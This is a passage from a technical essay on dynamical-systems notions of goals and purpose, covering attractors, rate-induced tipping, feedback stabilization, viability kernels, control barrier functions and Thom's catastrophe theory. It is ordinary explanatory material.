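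In the equation dx = −x dt + √(2ε) dW, the difference between two trajectories driven by the same noise shrinks like e⁻ᵗ, because the noise cancels in the subtraction. The random attractor is a single moving point. In general, Crauel and Flandoli obtain only convergence in probability, a weaker kind of forward convergence. The chance that the state is more than a given distance from the attractor goes to zero, but for a particular realization of the noise, large gaps may still recur, more and more rarely.

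Under this definition, adding noise to the double-well system reduces its two attractors to one attracting random point. Crauel and Flandoli showed this in 1998 for systems of this kind, according to Callaway, Doan and colleagues (2013) in *The dichotomy spectrum for random dynamical systems and pitchfork bifurcations*. If one copy of the system starts in each well and the same noise acts on both, the noise eventually pushes one copy over the hump while the other stays in its well, and the two draw together. At a noise strength of ε = 0.025, this takes about 50,000 units of time on average, half as long as one copy needs to change wells. Callaway and colleagues point out that the convergence is not uniform, because two states move apart for as long as the noise holds them near the hump.

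Trajectories from all starting points then converge to the same state, but that state keeps switching between the wells, so it would be a mistake to call it the system's goal. A random attractor shows that the system's state no longer depends on where it started, which can happen without the system approaching anything fixed.

### Snapshots of a changing climate

A simulation can't start infinitely long ago, so researchers start many copies of a model from different states, run them all under the same changing law until the effects of the starting states have faded, and record where the copies are at one moment. They call this pattern a snapshot attractor. *Topological modes of variability of the wind-driven ocean circulation* (2025) followed 150,000 copies of a model of wind-driven ocean circulation. The pattern took 66 years to settle, then repeated about every 30 years, the period of the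 forcing.

Maraldi and colleagues applied the method to Lorenz's 1984 model of the mid-latitude atmosphere. One variable stands for the strength of the westerly winds and two for large atmospheric waves. The temperature contrast between equator and pole drives the motion. The researchers made this contrast vary with the seasons and fall by 2 units per century, and they ran the model from 50,000 random starting states.

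At the beginning of July in year 150 of the trend, the contrast was 1.99. With the contrast frozen at this value, the model had two attractors, a fixed point and a limit cycle, and about 98% of initial conditions led to the fixed point. But in the run with the moving contrast, all the trajectories were near the cycle that July, presumably because the preceding seasons had already carried them into its small basin. Forecasting from the sizes of the frozen basins would therefore have given the wrong attractor. Maraldi and colleagues advise caution because the model is very simple.

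A snapshot attractor can also split. In *The Snowball Earth transition in a climate model with drifting parameters* (2019), some copies of the climate end up frozen and others end up warm under the same parameter drift, so the average over all copies is a climate that almost none of them has.

### Targets that move too fast

The linear tracker can follow a target at any speed, if a large enough lag is acceptable. In most systems the pull has a maximum. Suppose the wells of the double-well system move to the right at speed v. Measured from the moving centre, the position y = x − vt obeys

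dy/dt = y − y³ − v,

which is the equation for a steady wind of strength v. At a speed of 0.2, a state in the right-hand well trails the bottom of the well by 0.12. At 0.4 it falls out of the well and from then on follows the left-hand one.

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, called such failures rate-dependent tipping, to distinguish them from escape by noise and tipping by loss of an attractor. Later papers call them rate-induced tipping. Their simplest example is

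dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, dλ/dt = r,

with μ positive. For every fixed λ there is a stable state at −λ − √μ and an unstable one at −λ + √μ, so no value of λ is dangerous in itself. Writing y = x + λ gives dy/dt = y² − (μ − r). If r is below μ, y settles at −√(μ − r), and the state follows the moving stable state with a lag of √μ − √(μ − r). If r exceeds μ, dy/dt is positive everywhere and x escapes to infinity from every start.

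The pull towards the stable state is strongest at y = 0, halfway to the unstable state, where its strength is μ, so the speed limit is μ. Extrapolating from small deviations would give a limit of 4μ, because the linear formula for the lag, r/(2√μ), leaves out the weakening of the pull. The limit is lower for a state that starts beyond the halfway point. For example, it is 0.75 when μ = 1 and the state starts at y = 0.5.

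The total distance matters as well as the speed. Suppose μ = 1, the system begins at rest in the stable state, and λ rises at a constant speed and then stops:

| Total rise in λ | Speed above which the state escapes |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | None |
| 3 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

Even an instantaneous rise in λ of less than 2 is harmless, because the system is still in the stable state's basin of attraction when λ stops.

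Ashwin and colleagues found the same effect in a simple model of the Earth's temperature. They moved its parameters smoothly from one set of values to another, and a stable temperature existed throughout. When the rate constant of the change was 0.18 per year, the temperature recovered, but at 0.19 it ran away. The middle 80% of the change took 24.4 years in the safe case and 23.1 years in the runaway case.

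Their example with one fast and one slow variable is more surprising. For every fixed λ, a single stable state attracts the whole plane. But if λ rises at a constant rate above a critical value (31/32 for one version, in the limit where the fast variable is infinitely fast), the system breaks away from that stable state. So a system can fail to follow its target even when the target's basin contains every possible state.

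Pullback attraction can be used to define rate-induced tipping in general. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek, 2015) uses it for parameters that shift from one constant value to another. The trajectory that was at the stable state in the distant past is a local pullback attractor, and the system tips if this trajectory does not end at the stable state's final position. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) extends the theory to any number of variables and proves that a system tracks its stable state if the change is slow enough. Roughly, some speed of change will cause tipping if the stable state for an earlier value of the parameter lies beyond the unstable threshold for a later value, as it does in the example above when λ rises by more than 2. The paper also points out that some systems return after tipping.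 For instance, certain nerve cells stay quiet while a voltage rises slowly to a very high level but fire if it rises quickly.

*Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (Barker, Fleurantin and colleagues, 2026) models a species that spreads by diffusion and can survive only if its population is dense enough. Its habitat moves to a place that suits it equally well. In simulations with a habitat of length 25, the species survived at any speed if the shift was below about 30. For longer shifts there was a critical speed, at which the population ended on the unstable state between survival and extinction. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026) describes two interacting populations that keep up when conditions change at a rate of 0.01 but die out permanently at 0.03.

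A system may have no single critical speed. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026) describes a system that always tracks the moving attractor below one speed and always tips above a higher one. Between those speeds, tracking and tipping alternate in a fractal pattern, so a slightly faster change can sometimes prevent tipping. If the moving attractor is a cycle, the outcome can also depend on the phase. *Rate-induced tipping from periodic attractors* (2017) describes this as partial tipping, in which only some of the states on the cycle escape. For chaotic attractors, *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* recommends using a distribution of tipping probabilities.

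### A goal that changes during the pursuit

When a system's goal changes while the system pursues it, pullback attraction is the right notion for finding where the system is now, after running for a long time. For example, it gives the tracker's lag. But the equation dx/dt = 2tx shows that pullback attraction doesn't determine whether the system will keep following the target. Forward attraction concerns the future, but a trajectory can be a forward attractor however far it is from the target today.

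Neither definition mentions the target. Someone who keeps changing a system's goal wants the state to come within some distance ε of the current goal and stay there as the goal moves. A trapping region that moves with the goal guarantees this. For the tracker, the interval within ε of the target is such a region if the pull at its ends, kε, exceeds the target's speed v. For the system with λ, the region y ≤ 0 is one if μ exceeds r. A definition of convergence to a moving goal therefore needs a limit on the goal's speed, and the size of the basin does not give one.

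Flint's definition has a fixed target set, but we can still apply it to a moving goal by including the goal's position g in the state. The condition "x is within ε of g" then describes a fixed set in the larger state space, even though x may never settle.

If the goal jumps, as it does when somebody edits the destination in the memory of Flint's robot, tracking requires enough time between jumps rather than a limit on the goal's speed. A tracker with k = 2 closes more than 99% of the gap in 3 units of time, so it can keep up with a destination that changes every 3 units but not with one that changes ten times as often. In a system with several basins, the state must also lie in the new goal's basin when the goal jumps.

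## Can any chosen state be made a target that is reached from every starting point?

The tracker follows its target because its law of motion contains a pull towards the target. To add such a pull, engineers start from a system dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is a control they can set, such as the torque of a motor. They look for a feedback law, a rule u = k(x) that computes the control from the present state. Substituting the rule gives an ordinary system, dx/dt = f(x, k(x)), whose attractors depend on the choice of k.

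If we add a control u to the double-well system, so that dx/dt = x − x³ + u, we can make any state the target. The law u = −2x gives dx/dt = −x − x³, so every start leads to 0, which used to be the boundary between the basins. For any other state c, the law u = x³ − 2x + c gives dx/dt = c − x. But this requires a strong enough control. If u can never exceed 0.3 in size, no law moves the state from 1 to −1, because the drift back toward 1 reaches 0.385 on the way.

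The system must also be able to stay in the target state. An arm passing through the vertical at one radian per second cannot stay in that state, whatever torque we apply.

### Control Lyapunov functions

A control Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it grows without bound far from the target. At every state except the target, some value of the input u must make V decrease, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function must decrease without any choice of input.

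Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example of an oscillator without friction, dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + u. The function V = (3/2)x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² changes at the rate

−x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² + (x₁ + 2x₂)u.

If x₁ + 2x₂ is not zero, a suitable u makes the rate negative. If it is zero, u has no effect, but the rate is −5x₂², which is already negative.

In 1983 Zvi Artstein proved that such a function is all we need when the control enters linearly, as in dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. These systems have a smooth control Lyapunov function exactly when some feedback law that is smooth everywhere except perhaps at the target makes the target asymptotically stable from every start. His proof did not construct the law. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied a formula. The rate of change of V is a + bu, where a is the part due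 to f and b is the effect of one unit of control. The formula is

k = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b,

with k = 0 where b = 0. It gives dV/dt = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the target.

For dx/dt = x³ + u we can take V = x²/2, so a = x⁴ and b = x, and the formula gives

u = −x³ − x√(x⁴ + 1), and therefore dx/dt = −x√(x⁴ + 1).

Without control, a state that starts at 1 reaches infinity after half a unit of time, but with control every state comes within 1 of the target in the same time.

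The formula uses little control when the system already moves the right way. For dx/dt = −x³ + u it gives u = x³ − x√(x⁴ + 1), which is only about −0.05 at x = 10. A law that cancelled the existing motion to obtain dx/dt = −x would need u = 990 there, which pushes away from the target. *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (2026) develops families of such laws, indexed by the penalty on control.

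### Circles and rotations

The states in these examples lie on a line or a plane, but the positions of a rotating arm form a circle. Suppose we control the arm's angular velocity directly, dθ/dt = k(θ), and want it to settle at θ = 0. Then k must be negative just past 0 and positive just before a full turn. If k is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, and an arm that starts there never moves. With k(θ) = −sin θ, for example, an arm that starts at θ = π stays there.

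The same limit applies to any asymptotically stable point. If every state in its basin follows its trajectory, with time sped up so that infinite time passes in one second, the whole basin shrinks continuously to that point. The shrinking is continuous at the last moment because Lyapunov stability keeps states that have come close to the point from leaving again. A circle cannot shrink to a point within itself, and neither can the set of all orientations of a rigid body, so neither can be the basin of an asymptotically stable point.

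In *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*, Bhat and Bernstein (2000) extended this to arms with inertia, whose state includes a velocity, and in effect to every mechanical system with a freely rotating part. Giving the controller a memory that changes continuously doesn't remove the obstruction.

According to the survey *Attitude Control of Rigid Bodies* (2022), a continuous control law can bring a rigid body to the desired orientation from all starts except a set of zero volume. From starts near that set, the body still reaches the target, but slowly. Under dθ/dt = −sin θ, an arm that starts a thousandth of a radian from the excluded point π takes about 7.6 units of time to come within a quarter turn of the target, and one that starts a millionth of a radian away takes about 14.5.

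### Unwinding

Some continuous controllers appear to beat this limit because they treat θ = 0 and θ = 4π as different states, although both are the same physical position. For an arm with unit inertia, the torque u = −θ − 2ω, where ω is the angular velocity, makes every solution converge to θ = 0, ω = 0. But if the arm is already at rest at the target position and the controller records its angle as 4π, the arm makes two full turns before it stops there again. Bhat and Bernstein call this unwinding.

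This happens because the law assigns different torques to the same physical state, so the law isn't a function of the arm's state. We can remove the ambiguity by always measuring the angle between −π and π, but the torque then jumps at the half-turn.

Spacecraft controllers can have the same fault. Engineers often describe an orientation by a quaternion, a list of four numbers, and two opposite quaternions, q and −q, represent the same orientation. Bhat and Bernstein examine a controller that treats q as the target and −q as an unstable resting state. A spacecraft that starts almost exactly in the desired orientation, but with a quaternion near −q, turns through up to 360 degrees to return to it, which wastes fuel and causes vibration. They also found claims of global asymptotic stability for controllers of this class in two earlier papers, although the equations had two resting states.

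### Brockett's condition

A continuous law can also fail in ordinary flat space. In 1983 Roger Brockett showed that a continuous feedback law can make a point asymptotically stable only if the system can produce every sufficiently small velocity. That is, for each small enough vector z there must be a state x and a control u with f(x, u) = z.

One proof uses a Lyapunov function for the controlled system to find a trapping region around the target. The region still traps trajectories if we subtract a small enough constant vector z from the velocity. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the altered velocity is zero at some state in the region, and the original velocity at that state is z.

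Brockett's example has three variables and two controls:

dx₁/dt = u₁, dx₂/dt = u₂, dx₃/dt = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁.

The velocity (0, 0, ε) requires u₁ = u₂ = 0, but then x₃ does not change either. So no continuous, time-independent feedback law makes the origin asymptotically stable. Yet we can steer the system from any state to any other. Moving (x₁, x₂) anticlockwise around a closed loop returns x₁ and x₂ to their old values and raises x₃ by twice the area inside the loop.

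A shopping cart has the same equations after a change of variables. It can roll forwards and turn but cannot slide sideways, so a cart directly beside its target and parallel to it must first turn one way or the other. Sontag explains that a control law that covers every starting point has to make this choice discontinuously somewhere.

A system can pass Brockett's test and still have no continuous feedback that brings every state to 0. Sontag discusses an example in the plane, with the state written as a complex number z, where dz/dt = z²u and u is real. It passes the test because it can produce every small velocity. At z = 1 the velocity is u, so u must be negative there to bring the state towards 0, and at z = −1 it must be positive. A continuous u must therefore be zero somewhere along any path from 1 to −1 that avoids 0, and a state at that point never moves.

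Jean-Michel Coron found a stronger necessary condition, which this system fails. As z goes once round the origin, the direction of z²u turns twice, but the velocity of a system that converges to a point in the plane must turn once. Coron's condition is not sufficient either. *A Refinement in Čech Cohomology of Coron's Necessary Condition* (2026) proves a stronger necessary condition, but states that probably no algebraic test of this kind can be both necessary and sufficient.

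### Jumps, clocks and memory

A system is asymptotically controllable if, from every starting point, some control brings the state to the target, and does so without large detours when the state starts nearby. Francis Clarke, Yuri Ledyaev, Sontag and Andrei Subbotin proved in 1997 that every such system has a feedback law, possibly discontinuous, that brings the state to the target in the same way. The controller measures the state at separate moments and holds the control fixed between measurements, which must be frequent enough for the method to work. Brockett's three-variable system is asymptotically controllable, so it can be stabilized this way.

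The weakness of a discontinuous law is its sensitivity to measurement error. Suppose an arm turns at speed 1 towards its target by the shorter route, so that its direction of rotation switches when it is half a turn away from the target. If the arm is just short of the half-turn and the sensor reads just past it, the controller moves the arm back towards the half-turn. Repeated errors of this kind, however small, can keep the arm near the half-turn forever if the measurements are frequent enough.

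Measuring less often helps. If the controller keeps each direction for 0.1 units of time, the arm moves 0.1 radians between measurements, and errors below 0.05 cannot hold it at the half-turn. However, the arm never settles exactly on the target and only stays within about 0.15 radians of it. Sontag gives a general version in which measurements must be frequent enough for convergence, but far enough apart for the errors to be small in comparison.

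He also reports that a feedback law can avoid this compromise, tolerating small errors under arbitrarily fast measurement, if and only if the system has a continuously differentiable control Lyapunov function. Brockett's system has none. If it had one, Artstein's theorem would give a feedback law that is continuous away from the origin. We could then weaken the controls near the origin to make the law continuous there too, but Brockett's condition rules out such a law.

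A second remedy is to let the law depend on time. Coron showed that this can stabilize systems that, like Brockett's, stand still when the controls are zero. One can picture the method in Brockett's system as steering (x₁, x₂) towards a point that circles the origin once every 2π units of time, at a distance r with r² = 0.1|x₃|. The point moves clockwise when x₃ is positive and anticlockwise when it is negative. If (x₁, x₂) follows the point, |x₃| shrinks at the rate 0.1|x₃|, and the circles shrink too.

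Such a law is continuous, so a small measurement error changes the command only a little. The law can still magnify errors near the target. In this example, an error of 0.0001 in x₃ at the origin produces circles of radius 0.003, about thirty times the size of the error.

Letting the control law vary with time does not remove the obstruction on a circle. If such a law brought every starting angle to the target and kept nearby angles near it at all times, all the starting angles would eventually lie in a short arc. No continuous motion can do this, because moving the whole circle into a short arc would tear it. Moulay (2013) studies global stabilization on a broader class of spaces of this type.

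The third remedy combines jumps with memory. The controller stores its chosen direction and reverses it only when the measured angle is more than 0.2 radians past the half-turn, on the side where the other route is shorter. With measurement errors below 0.2 radians, the arm reverses at most once. From some starting angles, it travels up to about 0.4 radians more than half a turn. The jump avoids the topological obstruction, and the stored direction makes the controller robust to measurement errors. Sontag describes a general controller of this type for every asymptotically controllable system. The controller simulates the system and resets the simulation when its prediction differs too much from the measurements.

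### Targets larger than a point

Flint's targets are usually sets of configurations, and a set can be easier to reach than any of its members. In Brockett's system, let r be the distance of (x₁, x₂) from the origin and take

u₁ = (1 − r)x₁/r + x₃x₂, u₂ = (1 − r)x₂/r − x₃x₁.

Then dr/dt = 1 − r and dx₃/dt = −r²x₃. Every trajectory that starts with r > 0 converges to a point on the ring r = 1, x₃ = 0. The law is continuous wherever r > 0, but no continuous law can make any single point of the ring asymptotically stable.

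Kvalheim and Koditschek, in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021), extended Brockett's condition to any compact target whose Euler characteristic is not zero. This number depends only on a set's shape, and is 1 for a point, 2 for a sphere and 0 for a ring. Kvalheim, in *Obstructions to asymptotic stabilization* (2022), gave further conditions for compact targets, based on his result that any two laws of motion that make the same compact set asymptotically stable can be deformed into each other near the set without the velocity becoming zero outside it. Engineers can use such conditions to avoid searching for controllers that do not exist.

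*On necessary conditions for feedback stabilizability* (Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson, 2026) covers feedback laws that may jump at the target. Suppose dx/dt = u, where u must always have length 1. The Brockett-type condition fails because small velocities are unavailable, yet moving straight towards the target at speed 1 reaches it from every start. The paper's replacement condition requires only that the system can produce velocities in every direction near the target, whatever their speed. Brockett's system fails this too, since it can never move purely along the x₃ axis. A law that stabilizes a point of that system without a clock must therefore also jump at points other than the target.

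Coarse targets also limit the shape of their basins. Jongeneel (2025), in *On topological properties of closed attractors*, studies when a target and its basin have the same shape, in the sense that the basin can shrink continuously onto the target. Earlier work had settled this for compact targets. Jongeneel extends the analysis to unbounded ones, such as the set of best settings of a neural network with far more parameters than training examples.

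### Convergence from every configuration

Flint requires convergence from every configuration in a basin, which may be smaller than the state space, so a rotating arm can still be an optimizing system. But the obstructions mean that if the resting state is asymptotically stable and the law is continuous, the basin must leave out some starting states.

A state on the circle can still attract trajectories from every starting angle without being Lyapunov stable, and Flint's definition literally requires only attraction. Bhat and Bernstein give the flow dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ)/2 as an example.

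A real switching controller cannot give the target both stability and a complete basin, because its voltage changes quickly but continuously. Flint counts the controller as part of the system, so the combined law of arm and electronics is continuous and the obstruction still applies. If the target orientation is stable, there is some state of arm and electronics from which the arm does not settle there, for example with the arm near the half-turn and the voltage balanced between the two directions.

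Such a state is usually unstable, so noise would soon push the system out of it. For systems with rotating parts, a definition that requires a stable target and a basin containing every configuration is therefore too strict, but requiring the basin to contain almost every configuration is not.

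## Is staying within limits a goal when the system converges on nothing?

The controllers in the previous section steer towards a target, but others only keep a system within limits. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This system allows any flight path that avoids the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that such systems leave the pilot's commands unchanged until they must override them to keep the aircraft safe.

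Computer scientists call a requirement to stay within limits a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the notion in 1977. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives convergence to a fixed point as an example of liveness and never leaving an invariant set as an example of safety. Under this division, the tendency to evolve towards a target that Flint requires of an optimizing system is a liveness property.

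### Nagumo's condition at the boundary

Let h be a smooth function of the state that is zero or positive at acceptable states and negative at all others, with a nonzero slope wherever h = 0. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the exact condition for a system to stay acceptable. If each start has only one trajectory, no trajectory leaves the acceptable set exactly when

dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0.

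Whether a trajectory stays within limits depends only on what happens at the boundary, because it cannot leave without crossing it. In the xy game, where the state circles the origin forever, suppose the acceptable states are those within a distance of 1 from the origin. Then h = 1 − x² − y² stays constant as the state moves, so the disc meets Nagumo's condition although the state converges on nothing. But unlike a trapping region, the disc has no inward flow at its boundary, so a steady outward drift, however weak, would eventually carry the state out.

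*The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) gives a version for closed sets of any shape, including sets with corners. The velocity at each state must point into the set or along its edge. The proof that this is enough uses approximate paths, built by repeatedly taking a short step in the direction of the velocity and then moving to the nearest point in the set. Because the velocity does not point outwards, each correction is small compared with the step. As the steps shrink, the corrections vanish, and some sequence of these paths converges to a solution that never leaves the set.

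Aubin calls a set viable if at least one solution from each starting point in the set stays inside it, and invariant if all solutions do. The two can differ when a starting point has several solutions. Under dx/dt = √|x|, a state at 0 can stay there forever or follow x = t²/4, so the set {0} is viable but not invariant. The difference matters most when somebody can choose a control, because each choice gives a different solution.

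### The viability kernel of a braking car

The viability kernel of an acceptable set contains the states from which some course of action keeps the system in that set forever. Suppose a car at position p has speed v, and the driver can change the speed at a rate u between −5 and 5 m/s². A wall stands at p = 100 m, so the acceptable states have p ≤ 100 m.

A car moving at 20 m/s needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so it is in the kernel only up to the 60 m mark. For any forward speed, the kernel consists of the states with

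p + v²/10 ≤ 100.

The left-hand side changes at the rate v(1 + u/5). Full braking, u = −5, keeps it constant, and any other choice makes it rise while the car moves forward. Once it exceeds 100, the driver cannot bring it back down before the car hits the wall. For example, a car at 70 m moving at 20 m/s is still acceptable, but it will hit the wall within 2 seconds at 10 m/s or more. Of all the combinations of a position between 0 and 100 m and a speed between 0 and 30 m/s, 30% are acceptable now but leave the driver no way to avoid the wall.

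The acceptable set itself fails Nagumo's condition. A car that reaches the wall with positive speed keeps moving forward whatever the driver does, because braking changes the speed before it changes the position. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) corrects the position limit in the same way, by adding the stopping distance to it.

The kernel also depends on the controls. If a wet road halves the car's braking, the car needs 80 m to stop and must start braking at the 20 m mark.

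The kernel can be empty. Flint mentions a heat regulator that keeps a house within a desired range, say 18°C to 22°C. If the weather is so cold that the heater at full power can hold the house only at 15°C, the house will eventually leave the range wherever in it the temperature starts. Aubin's finite-time version of the kernel contains the states that can stay acceptable up to a time T. If the house's gap from 15°C shrinks by a factor of e every 20 hours, the house can stay in range for the next ten hours only if it starts at about 20°C or above. This matches Flint's suggestion that an optimizing system need only tend towards its target up to some time T.

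### How staying differs from converging

Viability does not require attraction. A driver at the 20 m mark with a speed of 20 m/s can stop at 60 m, stop just short of the wall, or drive back and forth indefinitely. All of these trajectories are equally acceptable, and a push from one to another needs no correction if the car is still in the kernel. The acceptable set also doesn't have to be small, whereas Flint's target must be smaller than its basin.

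A system that has not reached its target may still do so, but a system that breaks a limit does so at a definite moment and cannot undo it by returning. Convergence therefore does not guarantee viability. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that an asymptotically stable set is always invariant, but this protects only states already in the set. Suppose a system follows the spiral dx/dt = −x − y, dy/dt = x − y, which always converges to the origin, but breaks if x exceeds 1. If it starts at (0, −4), then x = 4e⁻ᵗ sin t, which passes 1 after about 0.37 units of time, so the system breaks on its way to the origin.

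Flint excludes the capped bottle because its target fills its basin, but viability theory treats this as a satisfactory case. The acceptable states are those with all the water inside. With the cap on, the kernel is the whole acceptable set, but with the cap off, water evaporates from almost every arrangement and the kernel is nearly empty. The difference between these two kernels is the cap's contribution, and we can describe it without calling the bottle an optimizer. Flint also excludes the bottle because a molecule placed outside does not return, but that concerns states outside the acceptable set, about which the kernel gives no information.

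### Getting back inside

Aubin's capture basin of a set contains every state, inside or outside the set, from which some solution reaches the set in finite time. In the double-well system, the capture basin of the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 is all the positive numbers, the same as the basin of attraction of 1. But the capture basin of the point 1 is only that point, because trajectories that start elsewhere can approach 1 but never reach it.

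The viable-capture basin adds the limits by including only the states from which the system can reach the target before it leaves the acceptable set. For the spiral, it excludes (0, −4) however small a region around the origin we choose as the target. For the car, the viable-capture basin of "at rest, short of the wall" is the viability kernel, since a car that can avoid the wall forever can also stop. An optimizing system with a coarse target combines capture and viability, because its state must reach the target from outside and then stay there.

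Control barrier functions put both into one rule. They are the counterpart for limits of control Lyapunov functions. For the car we can take h = 100 − p − v²/10, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. A simple way to keep h positive is to forbid it to fall, but since dh/dt = −v(1 + u/5), a car moving forward would then have to brake fully wherever it was. Ames and colleagues require only that some available control satisfies

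dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the limit h may fall quickly, near the limit it must fall slowly, and at the limit the rule becomes Nagumo's condition. With α(h) = h, when we measure time in seconds, the rule for the car is u ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s it gives:

| Position | h | Greatest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 20 m | 0 |
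| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

A computer can then choose, at each moment, the permitted control closest to what the driver wants.

Outside the safe set h is negative, so the rule forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues show that the set is then asymptotically stable, which helps when noise or model errors push the state out. Older barrier functions, such as 1/h, become infinite at the boundary and give no guarantee for states beyond it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that the attraction depends on using functions that are zero at the boundary. If α(h) = γh and a disturbance lowers dh/dt by at most d, then h eventually stays above any level lower than −d/γ. This is the same kind of bound that input-to-state stability gives.

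A safe set can attract states from outside it, however, only if the system has control to spare. At 70 m and 20 m/s the rule requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which the car cannot do. In general, a system in an acceptable state outside the viability kernel cannot enter the kernel without first breaking a limit, since otherwise that state would belong to the kernel. A safe set can therefore attract acceptable states from outside only if it is smaller than the kernel. If the designer assumes brakes of 4 m/s², for example, a car at 55 m and 20 m/s is outside the safe set, because it would need 50 m to stop and has 45 m. Its stronger real brakes bring it back into the set in about 1.2 seconds.

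Ames and colleagues also combine limits with targets. In their cruise control, reaching the chosen speed is a soft requirement that the controller may relax, and keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead is a hard one.

### The case for limits as the basic form of purpose

The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby described an organism as alive while its state stays inside a region bounded by absolute physiological limits. Researchers now call variables with such limits, such as body temperature, essential variables. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, define death in a model as reaching the boundary with an outward velocity, which is the same as violating Nagumo's condition.

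One argument is that attractors alone cannot describe survival, because an organism dies before it reaches its attractor, thermal equilibrium with its surroundings. If an organism's goal were the state it finally settles into, that goal would be death. Defining the goal as staying within limits avoids this mistake.

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) argues that an agent almost always has to survive to do well by any measure over time, so a viability function captures the minimal component that nearly all utility functions share.

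Limits alone don't require a system to accomplish anything. A car that never moves avoids hitting the wall, but it doesn't take its driver anywhere. A deadline, however, can turn the goal of reaching a state into one of staying within limits. If builders must finish a house by day 100, we can add the date to the state and declare every state after day 100 without a house unacceptable. The kernel then contains the states from which the builders can still finish in time and keep the house standing. Ames and colleagues did something similar for a walking robot whose foot had to land on a stepping stone, replacing this condition on the end of the step with two limits on the foot's position throughout the step. This approach fails without a deadline, because a requirement to finish "eventually" doesn't rule out any state at any particular time.

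McShaffrey and Beer assume that an organism needs some kind of attractor to survive robustly. The circling state in the xy game shows that this is not strictly necessary, since trajectories that start nearby inside the disc also stay inside. But if a compact region keeps trajectories inside with a margin against lasting disturbances, it is a trapping region and so contains an attractor. That attractor may fill much of the region and be unrelated to what anyone wants.

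### The rock

A rock on a beach also stays within limits. Flint compares the capped bottle to a rock, because chemical bonds hold the rock's molecules together and it does not evolve towards anything. If the acceptable states are those in which the rock is in one piece, it stays viable far longer than any animal. The marble in a bowl, unlike the rock, returns after a push. The 2018 paper on semantic information requires its viability function to apply to any physical system, including a rock, and leaves the choice of function to the scientist. It suggests that we might one day derive the function objectively, for instance from the system's attractors, but viability would then depend on attractors, the concept it was supposed to replace.

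One reply is to ask how much survival depends on what the system does. *Cognition spaces* (2026) measures viability by the distance from a boundary at which the system loses its organization, and defines agency as the sensitivity of expected total viability over a period to the system's own policy of action. A rock scores zero because it has no policy. But the score also depends on the danger. A driver 60 m from a wall at 20 m/s scores high because only full braking will prevent a crash, while the same driver in a parked car scores low. An animal asleep in a safe burrow would therefore hardly count as an agent.

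*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defines goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance" but denies that persistence is sufficient for agency. It notes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but the norms for their persistence have different sources. A cell must itself replace the enzymes and membranes that keep it going as they decay. A rock does not rebuild itself this way, and people choose the range a thermostat keeps.

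This condition excludes the rock because it depends on how a system produces its own parts, which neither the acceptable set nor its kernel describes. It is also much stricter than Flint's definition. His square-root program and vase-carrying robot do not rebuild themselves, and their goals come from outside. The same is true of the system that saved the F-16, which kept within a limit that mattered to the pilot but not to the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not rule out artificial agents, since a synthetic system that maintained itself in the relevant way could qualify.

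## What does the rise and fall of catastrophe theory show about explaining purpose by dynamics?

The French mathematician René Thom tried to explain the forms and purposes of organisms with attractors half a century before the current work on viability and agency. In his 1972 book *Stabilité structurelle et morphogénèse*, he treated a stable form in a developing embryo as an attractor, and a sudden change of form, which he called a catastrophe, as the loss of one attractor and a move to another. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman named the subject catastrophe theory and applied it to dogs, prisons, wars and stock markets. Its reputation collapsed within about ten years, and some of the objections that caused this also bear on Flint's target sets.

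### Thom on purpose

*Finality in Biology*, an extract from the English translation of the book (Thom, 1975), starts with leaves that turn towards the light. Biologists can explain the movement by a growth substance that responds to light. To explain why the movement is so good for the plant, they appeal to natural selection, an answer Thom dismisses as lazy and unverifiable.

Thom preferred a comparison with mechanics. We can calculate the path of a thrown ball moment by moment from the forces on it, or find it by minimizing a single quantity, the action, over the whole flight. Both methods give the same path, although the second makes the ball seem to aim at something. Thom thought that every self-regulating process in biology has a similar double description, and that a line of organisms probably evolves so as to minimize some function S, which measures complexity.

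However, we can write down a ball's action from its mass and the forces on it before we know its path, and Thom did not say how to calculate S for any organism. As with Lyapunov functions, the existence of S alone would prove little. Thom also expected metabolism to favour useful mutations slightly, but he thought the effect was probably very weak, so failing to detect it would hardly have counted against his idea.

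### Seven ways to lose an attractor

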